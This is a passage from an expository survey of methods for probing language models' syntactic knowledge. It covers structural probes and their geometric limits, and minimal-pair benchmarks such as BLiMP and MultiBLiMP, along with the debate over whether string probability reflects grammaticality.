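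The probes were tested on multilingual BERT with 13 treebanks in different languages. DepProbe has 127,000 trained parameters, DirProbe has 197,000, and a full parser that also adjusts the language model has 183 million. On average, DepProbe found the right head for 67% of words and both the right head and the right relation for 60%. DirProbe, which doesn't label relations, found the right head for about 70%. The parser found the right head for 91% and both head and relation for 88%.

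DepProbe gets its labels from a probing classifier that works alongside the structural probe, not from distances. This is possible because every word in a tree has at most one head, so the type of a link can be treated as a label on the dependent.

The Polar Probe uses a single map instead. A structural probe uses only the length of the difference between two mapped vectors, while the Polar Probe also uses its direction. If $s$ and $s'$ are the difference vectors for two links, training adds the following penalty to the usual distance error:

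$$\bigl(\cos(Bs,Bs')-\mathbf{1}[\text{same type}]\bigr)^2$$

The second term is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 otherwise, so the penalty pushes links of the same type to point the same way and links of different types to be perpendicular. The researchers then average the vectors of each type to get a prototype. They give a new link the type of the prototype it lines up with best, and the sign of the cosine shows which word is the head. In the example, the link between "cat" and "chases" should line up with the subject prototype, and the link between "mouse" and "chases" with the object prototype.

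Diego-Simón and colleagues also measured how well direction alone separates the types of link. Their score is the probability that two links of the same type point in more similar directions than two links of different types, so chance is 50%. The Polar Probe scored 95%, the raw vectors 80% and the ordinary structural probe 74%. Training the structural probe only on distances therefore removed some of the information about link types in the raw vectors.

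The Polar Probe aims to match tree distances and to give links of the same relation the same direction, but these aims can conflict. In "big old dogs", both adjectives depend on "dogs" through the same relation. Exact tree distances require their links to be perpendicular, which puts "big" and "old" a squared distance of 2 apart. If the links instead have the same direction and both have length 1, "big" and "old" are at the same point, and a spanning tree would link them to each other. The probe can only trade the two aims off, and the researchers gave the angular penalty ten times the weight of the distance error.

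### Word meanings and word order

The three conditions do not restrict the method to syntax. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) applies it to word order and to the hierarchy in WordNet, a database that places words under more general ones, such as "dog" under "animal". For word order, the distance between two words is the number of positions between them, and a word's depth is its position in the sentence.

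They also changed the form of the probe. Any matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along each axis and a second rotation, and the second rotation does not change distances. An orthogonal structural probe therefore learns one rotation, which several tasks can share, and a separate list of stretching factors for each task. The factors show which directions in the vector space each task uses.

The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true values at the best layer of BERT-large, with a separate probe for each target. The random trees are a check on memorisation, so their scores are for the training data.

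| Target | Distance between words | Depth of each word |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency tree | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| WordNet hierarchy | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Position in the sentence | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Random trees | 0.22 | 0.14 |

A structural probe can fit both new targets exactly, because the hierarchy that the researchers used is a tree and word order is a chain, which is a tree without branches. To fit word order, each step from one word to the next must be perpendicular to all the earlier steps. If the words lay along a straight line, the squared distances between them would grow too fast. The high scores for position are unsurprising, because BERT adds a vector for each position before its first layer.

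The WordNet result is harder to interpret. Limisiewicz and Mareček looked words up by their dictionary form, so the distance between "dog" and "cat" is the same in every sentence. A map could learn part of the hierarchy word by word, and the random trees don't test for that. Also, only part of the hierarchy can be recovered from a sentence, because a spanning tree over its nouns leaves out general terms, such as "animal", that the sentence doesn't contain.

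When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained the probes together on layer 16, the distance probe for syntax used 126 directions and the one for WordNet used 131, with none in common. The probes for syntax and word position shared 23 directions. They suggest that these two overlap because word positions often indicate which words are linked.

### Program code and constituents

Programs have syntax trees too, but in a program's abstract syntax tree only the leaves are tokens. The nodes above them stand for units such as "if statement" or "assignment". Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, applied the structural probe directly to the distances between tokens in such trees. On Python code, the rank correlation was 0.85 for CodeBERT, a model trained on code and its documentation, and 0.86 for its successor GraphCodeBERT. CodeBERT's vectors before its first layer scored 0.60.

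This is good evidence for the distances, but it doesn't show that the tree can be recovered. Code tokens are the leaves of the syntax tree, and two leaves are always at least two links apart. For example, "for" and "in" at the start of a Python loop are two links apart because they have the same parent. A spanning tree over the tokens links them directly, so it can't be the syntax tree. Exact distances between leaves would still determine how the tree branches, but a researcher would need a different procedure to rebuild it, and the names of the inner nodes would be missing. *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (2022) questions whether distance in these trees corresponds to syntactic distance, and uses classification tasks instead.

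The same difficulty comes up with constituents, the nested phrases that many linguists use in place of dependency links. One solution is to use only the distances between neighbouring words, where the distance is the height of the smallest phrase containing both. In "Dogs near Rex bark", "near Rex" is a phrase inside "Dogs near Rex", which combines with "bark" to form the sentence. The distance is 2 between "Dogs" and "near", 1 between "near" and "Rex", and 3 between "Rex" and "bark". Splitting the sentence at the largest distance, then splitting each part the same way, recovers the phrases. *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (2022) points out that any $n-1$ such numbers determine one unlabelled binary tree over $n$ words.

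In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022) used this idea to recover complete syntax trees for code. They reversibly converted each tree to a binary one, and trained a map so that the squared distances between neighbouring tokens came in the right order. To restore the names of the inner nodes, they compared the difference between two neighbours' vectors with a learned vector for each type of node. They scored the result with F1, which combines the share of predicted units that are correct with the share of true units that the probe finds. GraphCodeBERT scored 0.75 on Python, against 0.37 for a version of CodeBERT with random layers. RoBERTa, which was trained on English text, scored 0.68.

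Fitting only the distances between neighbouring tokens makes the geometric claim much weaker, because placing the tokens along a line with the right gaps reproduces any list of such distances. Every binary tree therefore fits, so the evidence in AST-Probe comes only from the difference between trained and random models.

Researchers have looked for constituency structure in ordinary language in several ways. *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (2021) kept the distances between all pairs of words and trained a map on constituency trees. *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* (2020) built trees from the distances between a model's vectors for neighbouring words, without training a map. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) used classifiers.

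### Graphs that are not trees

Some annotation schemes for meaning let a word depend on several others. In "Dogs chase and catch cats", "dogs" and "cats" are arguments of both verbs. If a scheme records only the links between verbs and their arguments, this sentence has four links, which form a loop.

A structural probe can still fit this graph exactly. The two verbs can be placed at opposite corners of a square with sides of length 1, and the two nouns at the other corners. Each verb is then 1 from each noun, and the squared length of each diagonal is 1 + 1 = 2, which is the number of links between the two verbs and between the two nouns. A spanning tree would have only three links, so it would miss one of the graph's four. Linking every pair whose predicted squared distance is below 1.5 would recover all four.

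With three shared arguments, as in "Ann offered and gave Bo books", an exact fit is impossible. This follows from a short derivation:

1. "Ann", "Bo" and "books" are two links from each other, so they must form an equilateral triangle with a squared side of 2. The squared distance from its centre to each corner is a third of that, 2/3.
2. "Offered" must be at distance 1 from all three corners, so it lies directly above or below the centre, at a squared height of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The same is true of "gave".
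3. The verbs are furthest apart when they are on opposite sides of the triangle. Their distance is then 2 × √(1/3), and its square is 4/3.

The graph requires a squared distance of 2. Extra dimensions don't help, because the verbs can never be further apart than the sum of their distances from the centre of the arguments. In general, if two verbs share $k$ arguments and have no direct link, their squared distance can be at most $4/k$, which reaches the required 2 for two arguments but falls short for three or more.

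A general test gives the same answer. For any points $x_i$ and any weights $c_i$ that add up to zero,

$$\sum_{i<j}c_ic_j\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2=-\Bigl\lVert\sum_i c_ix_i\Bigr\rVert^2\le 0$$

Each verb gets a weight of 3 and each argument a weight of −2. The pair of verbs contributes 9 × 2 = 18, the six links contribute −6 each, and the three pairs of arguments contribute 4 × 2 = 8 each. The total is 18 − 36 + 24 = 6, which is above zero, so no arrangement of points has these distances.

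Only one of the ten distances has to be wrong, and only by 2/3, but this error affects the recovered graph. At a squared distance of 4/3, the two verbs would fall below the threshold of 1.5 and be linked, although the annotation doesn't link them. A lower threshold would work for perfect predictions, but the lengths of true links in BERT-large vary too much between relations. If the annotation scheme did link the two verbs, the required distance would be 1 and the graph would fit.

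A different kind of distance might seem to be the solution. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, observed that a structural probe learns a distance function, and replaced the usual one with

$$d(h_i,h_j)^2=2-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The number of trained values stays the same. On multilingual BERT, the percentage of correct links rose in all six languages tested, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. One proposed explanation for the gain is that this distance resembles the formula BERT uses for self-attention. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) later simplified the design of these probes.

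However, the new formula doesn't extend the range of structures that can fit. It is still a straight-line distance, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, so the inequality above applies and the graph with three shared arguments still doesn't fit. The squared distance also can never exceed 2, whereas words in a tree are often further apart. In English, Finnish and Korean, the new formula predicted the links more accurately but the order of the distances less accurately.

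Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, built a probe that measures distances in hyperbolic rather than Euclidean space. Volume in hyperbolic space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a full tree grows with depth. On layer 16 of BERT-large, their probe got 85.9% of links correct, compared with 81.7% for the ordinary Euclidean probe, and raised the correlation for distances from 0.87 to 0.90. It did slightly worse than the Euclidean probe on ELMo's context-free vectors, so it is not simply a stronger parser. Chen and colleagues do not conclude that BERT's syntax is hyperbolic.

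The shared-argument graph fits slightly worse in hyperbolic space, even though that space suits trees. With the hyperbolic version of Pythagoras' theorem and the curvature Chen and colleagues used, the same derivation gives a maximum squared distance of about 1.2 between the verbs.

### Turning labels into distances

Any labelling can be written as a distance, so one could object that the requirement for numbers excludes nothing. The distance would be 0 between words with the same label and 1 between words with different labels. For parts of speech, all nouns would be at one point, all verbs at another, and so on, with every two points at distance 1. Points can be arranged this way for any number of labels.

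The objection is formally correct, but the resulting probe would effectively be a classifier. The trained map would place each word near the point for its label, and the researcher would label a new word by finding the nearest point. The researcher would also need labelled examples to name the groups, because the distances alone wouldn't identify which point stands for nouns.

Suppose a structural probe is trained to sort words into groups, with a distance of 0 within a group and 1 between groups. Every possible grouping has an exact arrangement at those distances, so a good fit shows only that the probe's map can separate the groups. By contrast, a good fit to tree distances is evidence for a particular layout, because tree distances constrain each other. The grouping test is also stricter than it needs to be, because the map has to erase every difference between nouns to bring them to one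 point, while a classifier only has to find a boundary between nouns and other words.

Chen and colleagues, for example, adapted their hyperbolic probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews by adding one point for "positive" and one for "negative". To score a review, they summed the distances from its words to each point, and they trained the probe with cross-entropy, a standard loss for classifiers. It labelled 84.9% of reviews correctly at layer 9 of BERT-base, against 81.7% for a version with straight-line distances. The training data contained only a label for each review, with no distances to match. The Polar Probe's angular penalty works similarly, with a target of 1 for links of the same type and 0 for the rest.

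### Dependence on the chosen grammar

A set of numbers can meet all three conditions and still describe a language poorly. Universal Dependencies and Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies assign different distances between "Rex" and "bark", but both analyses are trees, so a structural probe can fit either.

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, from May 2026, calls parses based on Universal Dependencies "merely a lower bound" on the syntax that models encode. Its evidence is that the probe gave different distances between pronoun and verb in "think he ate", "see him eat" and "expect him to eat", although the annotated distance should be the same. The differences were about 5% to 20% of the probe's average distance for such pairs. They did not depend on using different main verbs, since the distance was still longer in "expect him to eat" than in "expect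 he ate" in all 13 models when both questions used "expect".

The argument requires the annotated distance to be constant. When the paper's items were parsed automatically with spaCy, the distance did not vary in 98.8% of them. But the paper also mentions another analysis, in which "him" depends on the main verb. This puts "him" and "eat" two links apart in "expect him to eat", while "he" and "ate" are one link apart in "think he ate".

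If the annotators of the training treebank often used the second analysis, the probe could have learned the longer distances for "him" from its training target, and phases would not be needed to explain them. The extra word "to" might then explain why "him to eat" had a longer distance than "him eat". The experiment that replaced the main verb's representation would also be consistent with this, because the main verb determines which analysis applies. Checking how the treebank annotates such sentences would directly test the paper's claim.

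## Behavioural probes and the tasks they can test

Behavioural probes mostly don't require choosing between grammars. Universal Dependencies and its surface-syntactic alternative differ on whether "near" or "Rex" is the head of "near Rex", but linguists who use either scheme accept "Dogs near Rex bark" and reject "Dogs near Rex barks". A behavioural probe needs only that judgement, but it can't test the many properties that don't affect which strings people accept or expect.

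### Choosing between two strings

The two sentences above are a minimal pair, since they differ only at the verb, and that difference makes one acceptable and the other not. These invented figures show what a decoder might predict after "Dogs near Rex":

| Next word | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| are | 0.150 | 2.7 |
| bark | 0.004 | 8.0 |
| barks | 0.001 | 10.0 |

The model passes this forced choice because it gives "bark" four times the probability of "barks". The probability of "are" does not affect the result. Surprisal, defined here as $-\log_2 p$, gives the same result on a logarithmic scale, where "bark" scores 2 bits lower than "barks" because $2^2=4$.

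The usual score for a test set is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the acceptable string a higher probability, so guessing gives 50%. This score ignores how large the differences in probability are, a criticism Li notes. Some researchers therefore also report the average difference in log-probability.

A simpler method, calling a sentence acceptable if its probability is above some threshold, works badly. In Li's examples, the grammatical "Those narwhals come from Tuktoyaktuk" may well be less probable than the ungrammatical "The car are yellow", because its words are rare. The sentences in a minimal pair share nearly all their words, so the effect of rare words largely cancels out.

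Researchers can also compare the probabilities of whole sentences. If $c$ is the text before the verb and $r$ is the text after it, then

$$\log\frac{p(s^+)}{p(s^-)}=\log\frac{p(\text{bark}\mid c)}{p(\text{barks}\mid c)}+\log\frac{p(r\mid c,\text{bark})}{p(r\mid c,\text{barks})}$$

The first term is the comparison at the verb, and the second is the effect of the verb form on the rest of the sentence. The second term is essential when the evidence comes late. In "Are the dogs barking?", a decoder predicts the verb before it has received the subject, so its preference between "Is" and "Are" says nothing about agreement. The evidence appears at "dogs", as in these invented figures:

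| Start of the question | First word | "the" | "dogs" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the dogs | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Is the dogs | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000002 |

"Is" is the more probable first word, but the start with "Are" is five times as probable overall.

Scoring whole sentences also avoids a problem with tokenization. Suppose the tokenizer keeps "bark" whole but splits "barks" into "bark" and "s". The probability of the token "bark" then covers both words, so it can't be lower than the probability of "barks", and any model would pass this test. Scoring each sentence up to its full stop prevents this, because the model must also predict whether the word ends after "bark".

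With an encoder such as BERT, the researcher masks the verb and compares the probabilities of its two forms at that position, so the evidence for the correct form may also come after the verb. A masked position holds only one token, so if either form has more than one, the researcher can sum masked log-probabilities instead.

### From agreement to BLiMP

Much of the early work tested subject-verb agreement. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network like ELMo, on 9% of the sentences to predict whether the upcoming verb was singular or plural. It was wrong in only 0.83% of the test cases.

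Most of those cases were easy. A version of the network that received only the common nouns was wrong in 4.2% of them, so word order and a few nouns are usually enough. The harder cases contain what Linzen and colleagues called attractors, nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, always agreeing with the nearest noun would have been wrong every time, but the full network's error rate was about 6%. With four attractors, it was 17.6%.

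This network was trained on labelled verbs, so its results show what an LSTM can learn when trained on the task. Linzen and colleagues also tested a network trained only to predict the next word, and this experiment was a behavioural probe in the sense used here. The network did worse than chance on the hard cases, and they concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn such dependencies.

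Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, overturned much of that conclusion with better-tuned LSTMs, which also outperformed the earlier networks on the original test. The researchers also pointed out that in an ordinary sentence such as "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose the plural verb just because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't.

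To remove such cues, they took sentences from treebanks in four languages and replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. One of the resulting sentences begins "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", and the model is correct if it assigns a higher probability to "finds" than to "find". At least three words came between the two that had to agree. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, alongside the score of a baseline that always picks the form more common in the training text.

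| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | Baseline, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1% | 85.5% | 54.1% |
| English | 41 | 81.0% | 74.1% | 42.5% |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7% | 80.8% | 63.1% |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1% | 88.8% | 54.0% |

The LSTMs lost between 7 and 14 points on nonsense sentences but stayed far above the baseline, which is good evidence that they had learned something about agreement apart from meaning. The English figures are the least reliable, since they come from 41 original sentences and nine nonsense versions of each. Some English items were also ambiguous. For example, both "need" and "needs" can follow "if you have any questions or".

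BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, extended the method in 2020 to 12 areas of English grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, which its developers generated from templates and a vocabulary of about 3,000 items. One pair contrasts "The truck has clearly tipped over" with "The truck has ever tipped over". "Ever" is a polarity item, a word that needs a negative, a question or a similar context. Another pair contrasts "No boy knew fewer than six guys" with "No boy knew at most six guys". The developers also asked people to choose between the sentences, to check the pairs and provide a human score for comparison.

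A pair can still reward a model for the wrong reason. If a model always prefers "bark" to "barks", it will pass on "Dogs near Rex". In the same year, Jennifer Hu and others published tests of 34 grammatical phenomena that deal with this by using several conditions at once. For agreement, the researcher might cross two subjects with two verb forms:

| Start of the sentence | Required result |
|---|---|
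| Dogs near Rex | "bark" more probable than "barks" |
| The dog near Rex | "barks" more probable than "bark" |

The model passes only if both results hold. A model that always prefers the same form therefore fails, and one that guesses independently on each line passes only a quarter of the time. According to Li, models' scores on these tests did not always match how well they predicted text in general, so measuring text prediction can't replace testing grammar.

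### Results since 2025

The largest current test by number of languages also covers agreement. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) automatically generated 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. They found subjects and verbs in the Universal Dependencies treebanks, then used those treebanks and a database of word forms to replace each verb with a form that has the wrong number, person or gender.

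They tested 42 models. The two best, the base versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion, both averaged 90.2%. They scored about 99% in English, so tests of simple English agreement no longer distinguish good models. They scored 81.1% and 78.3% respectively on the 60% of languages that are least common on the web. Small models trained on a single language were significantly better than all the large ones in 14 languages, which suggests that large models often do badly in a language because it is a tiny part of their training text.

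The models' preference for the correct sentence fell when the sentence contained attractors or when the tokenizer split the correct verb form into more pieces than the incorrect one, but not when the subject and verb were farther apart. Further training to turn a base model into a chat assistant also lowered scores, from 90.2% to 85.8% for Gemma. A behavioural score therefore reflects tokenization and later training as well as grammar.

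Other phenomena are harder for models. *BLiMPPI* (2026) has 12,866 pairs that test polarity items in 33 languages. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 again did best, but versions of Llama and Qwen with 8 and 14 billion parameters did only about as well as single-language models trained on 100 megabytes of text. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports that models had scored as low as 17% on some long-range dependencies in a Japanese benchmark. Guessing would give about 50%, so the models must have systematically assigned higher probability to the unacceptable sentences. We can't tell from the score alone whether the cause was a wrong rule or an uncontrolled difference between the sentences.

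New benchmarks for single languages continue to appear, including *QFrBLiMP* (2025) for Quebec French and *TatBLiMP* (2026) for Tatar. Building one involves a trade-off between control, naturalness and size. Templates give thousands of well-matched but often odd sentences. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), for Romanian, has only about ten pairs for each construction, written by hand. Sentences from real text are natural, but a model may have seen them in training, so *RuBLiMP* (2024), for Russian, takes steps to remove such sentences.

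### What a task must provide

A behavioural probe can test a property only if the property changes which string is acceptable, or at least which is more probable. English subject-verb agreement does this in the present tense but usually not in the past, where "The dog barked" and "The dogs barked" have the same verb form. A model may still encode that "dogs" is plural, but a behavioural probe cannot detect this from the form of "barked".

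A behavioural probe also needs a pair of strings that differ only in the property being tested. Changing a single word is not always enough to produce one. *Copy First, Translate Later* notes that some pairs in an Indonesian benchmark require a judgement about which sentence is more plausible, so a model could get them right without any knowledge of Indonesian grammar. In Turkish, "The boys are walking" can be correctly translated with either a plural or a singular verb, so the two translations are not a valid minimal pair. In the Turkish treebanks that Jumelet and colleagues used, only 16% of verbs after a plural subject were plural. A model that learned Turkish well would therefore give the singular a higher probability, and a benchmark that accepted only the plural would mark it wrong.

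They guarded against this by counting how often subjects and verbs matched in each language, separately for each feature value and word order. They discarded a type of pair if its match rate was significantly below 90%. This check uses annotations, so large behavioural tests may also depend on treebanks, but only to construct the pairs, and the model never learns from the labels.

Next, the researcher needs the model's probabilities. Researchers can get these from open-weight models, but companies that sell access to a model often don't provide them. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, report that OpenAI removed access to probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. A researcher could instead sample many continuations and count them, but this is inefficient.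 With the invented probabilities above, 10,000 samples after "Dogs near Rex" would contain only about 40 cases of "bark" and 10 of "barks".

Finally, the evidence must reach the model before the prediction that the researcher scores. If a decoder is scored on one word, all the relevant evidence must come before that word. With whole-sentence scoring, the evidence can come anywhere as long as it affects the probability of some later word. Jumelet and colleagues scored whole sentences because many of the languages they studied allow the verb to come before the subject.

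### Parts of speech, ambiguity and languages without agreement

Part-of-speech tagging is easy to state as a labelling task but awkward to state as a choice between strings. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model treats "bark" in "Dogs near Rex bark" as a verb. Replacing it with a noun such as "tree" changes the word's meaning and frequency as well as its part of speech. If the researcher keeps the word, the two strings are identical and there is nothing to compare.

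A researcher can instead test the consequences of a part-of-speech label. After "The dogs heard a loud", a model should give "bark" a higher probability than "barked", because a noun fits there and a past-tense verb doesn't. An invented word can make the test cleaner. After "This is a dax. Here are two", a higher probability for "daxes" than for "daxed" would indicate that the model treats "dax" as a noun. Enough of these tests could cover most of what linguists mean by a noun, but each tests only one consequence in one context, and none requires the model to output the label.

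Behavioural probes are attractive because they don't depend on an annotation scheme, but this also means they can't test anything on which only the schemes differ. Suppose one scheme calls "this" in "this dog" a determiner and another calls it a pronoun. If both accept exactly the same sentences, no minimal pair can show which scheme the model's representations resemble. The same applies to whether "near" or "Rex" is the head of "near Rex".

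Ambiguous sentences cause a different problem. In "Mary saw the man with the telescope", the telescope either belongs to the man or is what Mary used to see him. In a dependency tree, "telescope" is linked to "man" in the first reading and to "saw" in the second. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the two structures, a probability for the string has to cover both:

$$p(s)=p(s,t_1)+p(s,t_2)$$

A language model gives an ambiguous sentence only one total probability, so the researcher can't tell how much each structure contributes to it, or whether the model distinguishes the structures at all. The researcher also can't compare the probabilities of two strings, because both readings use the same words in the same order.

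One solution is to add a second sentence that favours one reading. The researcher could compare the model's preference for "She put it back in its case" or "He put it back in its case", then repeat the comparison after an unambiguous sentence, such as "Mary saw the man who was holding the telescope", to allow for a general preference for "she" or "he". A change in preference would show that the model's predictions depend on who has the telescope. But this tests interpretation, and a model could pass without representing a link between "telescope" and either "saw" or "man". A structural probe or a classifier could be trained to predict that link, although the researcher would need sentences in which the intended reading is clear.

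Behavioural probes can test grammar in languages without agreement. Mandarin verbs do not change with their subject, but other Mandarin rules produce minimal pairs. For example, a noun after a number needs the right classifier, a small word that depends on the type of noun. The Chinese benchmark SLING tests this rule along with aspect, polarity items and relative clauses, according to *RuBLiMP*. However, researchers can't use one set of pairs to compare all languages. MultiBLiMP tests only agreement, and Jumelet and colleagues acknowledge that this favours Indo-European languages.

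### Does probability measure grammaticality?

All these tests assume that a model's preference for one string is evidence about its knowledge of grammar. Critics object that a grammatical sentence can be improbable and an ungrammatical one probable. Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical but was very improbable before he made it famous. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an ungrammatical example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table". People sometimes produce this sentence by mistake, so it is probably more common than many correct but complicated sentences about keys.

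No threshold on raw probability can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical strings, and few researchers now claim that a single probability can settle whether a sentence is grammatical. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most a million strings can have a probability of one in a million or higher. If sentences can be any length, a language has infinitely many grammatical ones, so nearly all of them fall below any threshold above zero. A language model also gives every ungrammatical string a probability above zero, so for each such string, infinitely many grammatical sentences are less probable.

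Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, use this point in a wider defence of minimal pairs. They assume that a speaker starts with a message $m$ and usually expresses it correctly, but makes an error with a small probability $\epsilon$. Under some further assumptions, the log-probabilities of the correct sentence $s$ and a version $s'$ with one error are approximately

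$$\log P(s)\approx\log P(m)$$

$$\log P(s')\approx\log P(m)+\log\epsilon+\log A$$

$A$ is a factor that they treat as constant. It depends on how many different errors are possible and on how probable the messages are that someone could have been trying to express with $s'$. Subtracting the second line from the first removes $P(m)$:

$$\log P(s)-\log P(s')\approx-\log(\epsilon A)$$

A sentence as improbable as Chomsky's can still be more probable than its ungrammatical partner. Without a matched partner, the probability of the message, $P(m)$, doesn't cancel, and differences in $P(m)$ can easily be larger than the effect of a grammatical error.

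The argument also shows when a pair will fail. GPT-2 gave a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". The ungrammatical string looks like a slip for "The moon emerges", and people write about one moon far more often than several. $A$ is large because the two strings have different most likely messages, even though they differ by only one letter.

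Hu and colleagues tested their predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As expected, the two sentences in a pair tended to be probable or improbable together. In controlled pairs, the larger the difference in probability, the larger the difference in people's ratings tended to be. GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of English pairs. When the researchers compared every grammatical sentence with every ungrammatical one across all pairs, the grammatical sentence scored higher at most 75% of the time.

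That was the best result for several scoring methods, including the syntactic log-odds ratio, which corrects for the length of a sentence and the frequency of its tokens:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(\log p(w_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})-\log p(w_n)\bigr)$$

Such a correction should help with a rare word like "Tuktoyaktuk", which lowers the probability of any sentence containing it, but it doesn't help with an unusual message in common words.

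Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, reject even the weaker claim about pairs. They argue that if researchers only ever compare grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, any difference in probability will look like a sign of grammar. They compare this to judging whether food is too salty from the diner's expression, which works only if salt is the only thing that could be wrong. To test the point, they changed the endings of 50 sentences in four ways:

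| Ending of "John was craving a glass of" | Type of ending |
|---|---|
| cold water | ordinary |
| cold beer | less frequent |
| cold tears | odd, but possible |
| cold laptops | in conflict with the meaning of the sentence |
| water cold | ungrammatical |

In all eight models tested, endings like "cold laptops" were significantly more surprising than the ungrammatical reversed endings. Endings like "cold tears" did not differ significantly from the reversed endings in seven models and were more surprising in the eighth. If probability tracked grammar specifically, the reversed endings should have been the most surprising.

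This is strong evidence against treating high surprisal as a sign of bad grammar. It's much weaker evidence against minimal pairs, because we would expect the same result from Hu and colleagues' account. "A glass of water cold" still conveys an ordinary message with one error, while "a glass of cold laptops" conveys a message that hardly anyone would want to express. The reversed endings may also be less bad than they look until the full stop, since the phrase could continue grammatically, as in "a glass of water cold enough to hurt his teeth". All eight models also assigned significantly higher surprisal to the ungrammatical endings than to the merely less frequent ones.

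Leivada and colleagues are right that the output is only a difference between two numbers and doesn't identify the cause. Researchers have to isolate the cause by controlling what differs within the pair. They can do this well for "bark" and "barks", and nonsense sentences or crossed conditions can improve the control further. The control may never be good enough for properties that are hard to separate from meaning, such as which noun a phrase modifies.

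Another response is to look for grammaticality in the model's vectors. Wang and colleagues damaged ordinary English sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a linear classifier on the vectors to tell the damaged sentences from the originals. The classifier separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences in BLiMP and two other English collections better than the model's probabilities did. It was worse than probability at separating plausible from implausible sentences, which suggests that it had learned something closer to grammar. On a Dutch set of minimal pairs, however, probability was more accurate than the classifier for all four models tested, in one case by 84% to 77%.

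Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, reached a similar conclusion with an even simpler classifier on 25 models. They subtracted the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones, then classified new sentences by whether their vectors pointed along or against the difference. Other properties of the sentences did not fully explain the result. Both studies suggest that models carry more information about grammar than can be read from their string probabilities, so failing a behavioural probe doesn't prove that a model lacks the information.

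### Asking the model in words

Chat models seem to be a counterexample to the earlier claim that behavioural probes can test only properties that affect the choice between strings. A researcher can ask a chat model whether "bark" is a noun or a verb, or who has the telescope in each reading of Mary's sentence. The question is an input and the answer is an output, so this is a behavioural probe under the definition used here, and it can cover any property that people can describe.

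The definition of a behavioural probe doesn't rule out asking the model a direct question about a sentence, but the question tests more than the property being probed. To answer correctly, the model has to understand terms such as "noun", apply them to the quoted sentence and report the result. As Hu and colleagues point out, a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" in training could know just as much about sentence structure and still be unable to answer.

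Hu and Levy measured how much the extra steps matter. For grammar, they used samples from BLiMP and from the tests that Hu and others published in 2020. They compared the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair directly, then tried three wordings of a question. In one, they asked the model whether a single sentence was good English and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In another, they gave it both sentences and asked for the number of the better one. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, in case a model was biased towards answering "1".

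Hu and Levy found that directly comparing the probabilities a model assigns was nearly always the most accurate method. The exceptions they list came from separate tests of word prediction and plausibility. Models that did better than chance on the questions did better when they were given both sentences than when they were given one. The further a task and its wording were from ordinary word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the direct probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question is not good evidence that the model lacks the underlying knowledge.

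Their six models came from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, which are now several generations old, and their prompts included no worked examples. Jumelet and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which questions gave better results than direct probabilities for larger models. Prompting is therefore not always the weaker test, and this reversal is further evidence that the two methods measure different abilities.

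Behavioural probes can also test whether a model can apply the grammatical rules it can explain. In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that large models could explain such rules but often failed to apply them when judging sentences. When the researchers gave models a short explanation of the relevant rule, written by a large model, before asking which of two sentences was grammatical, accuracy rose substantially on English, Chinese and Russian benchmarks. When the models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, the average accuracy gap between small and large models fell from its original 13.0 percentage points to 5.8.

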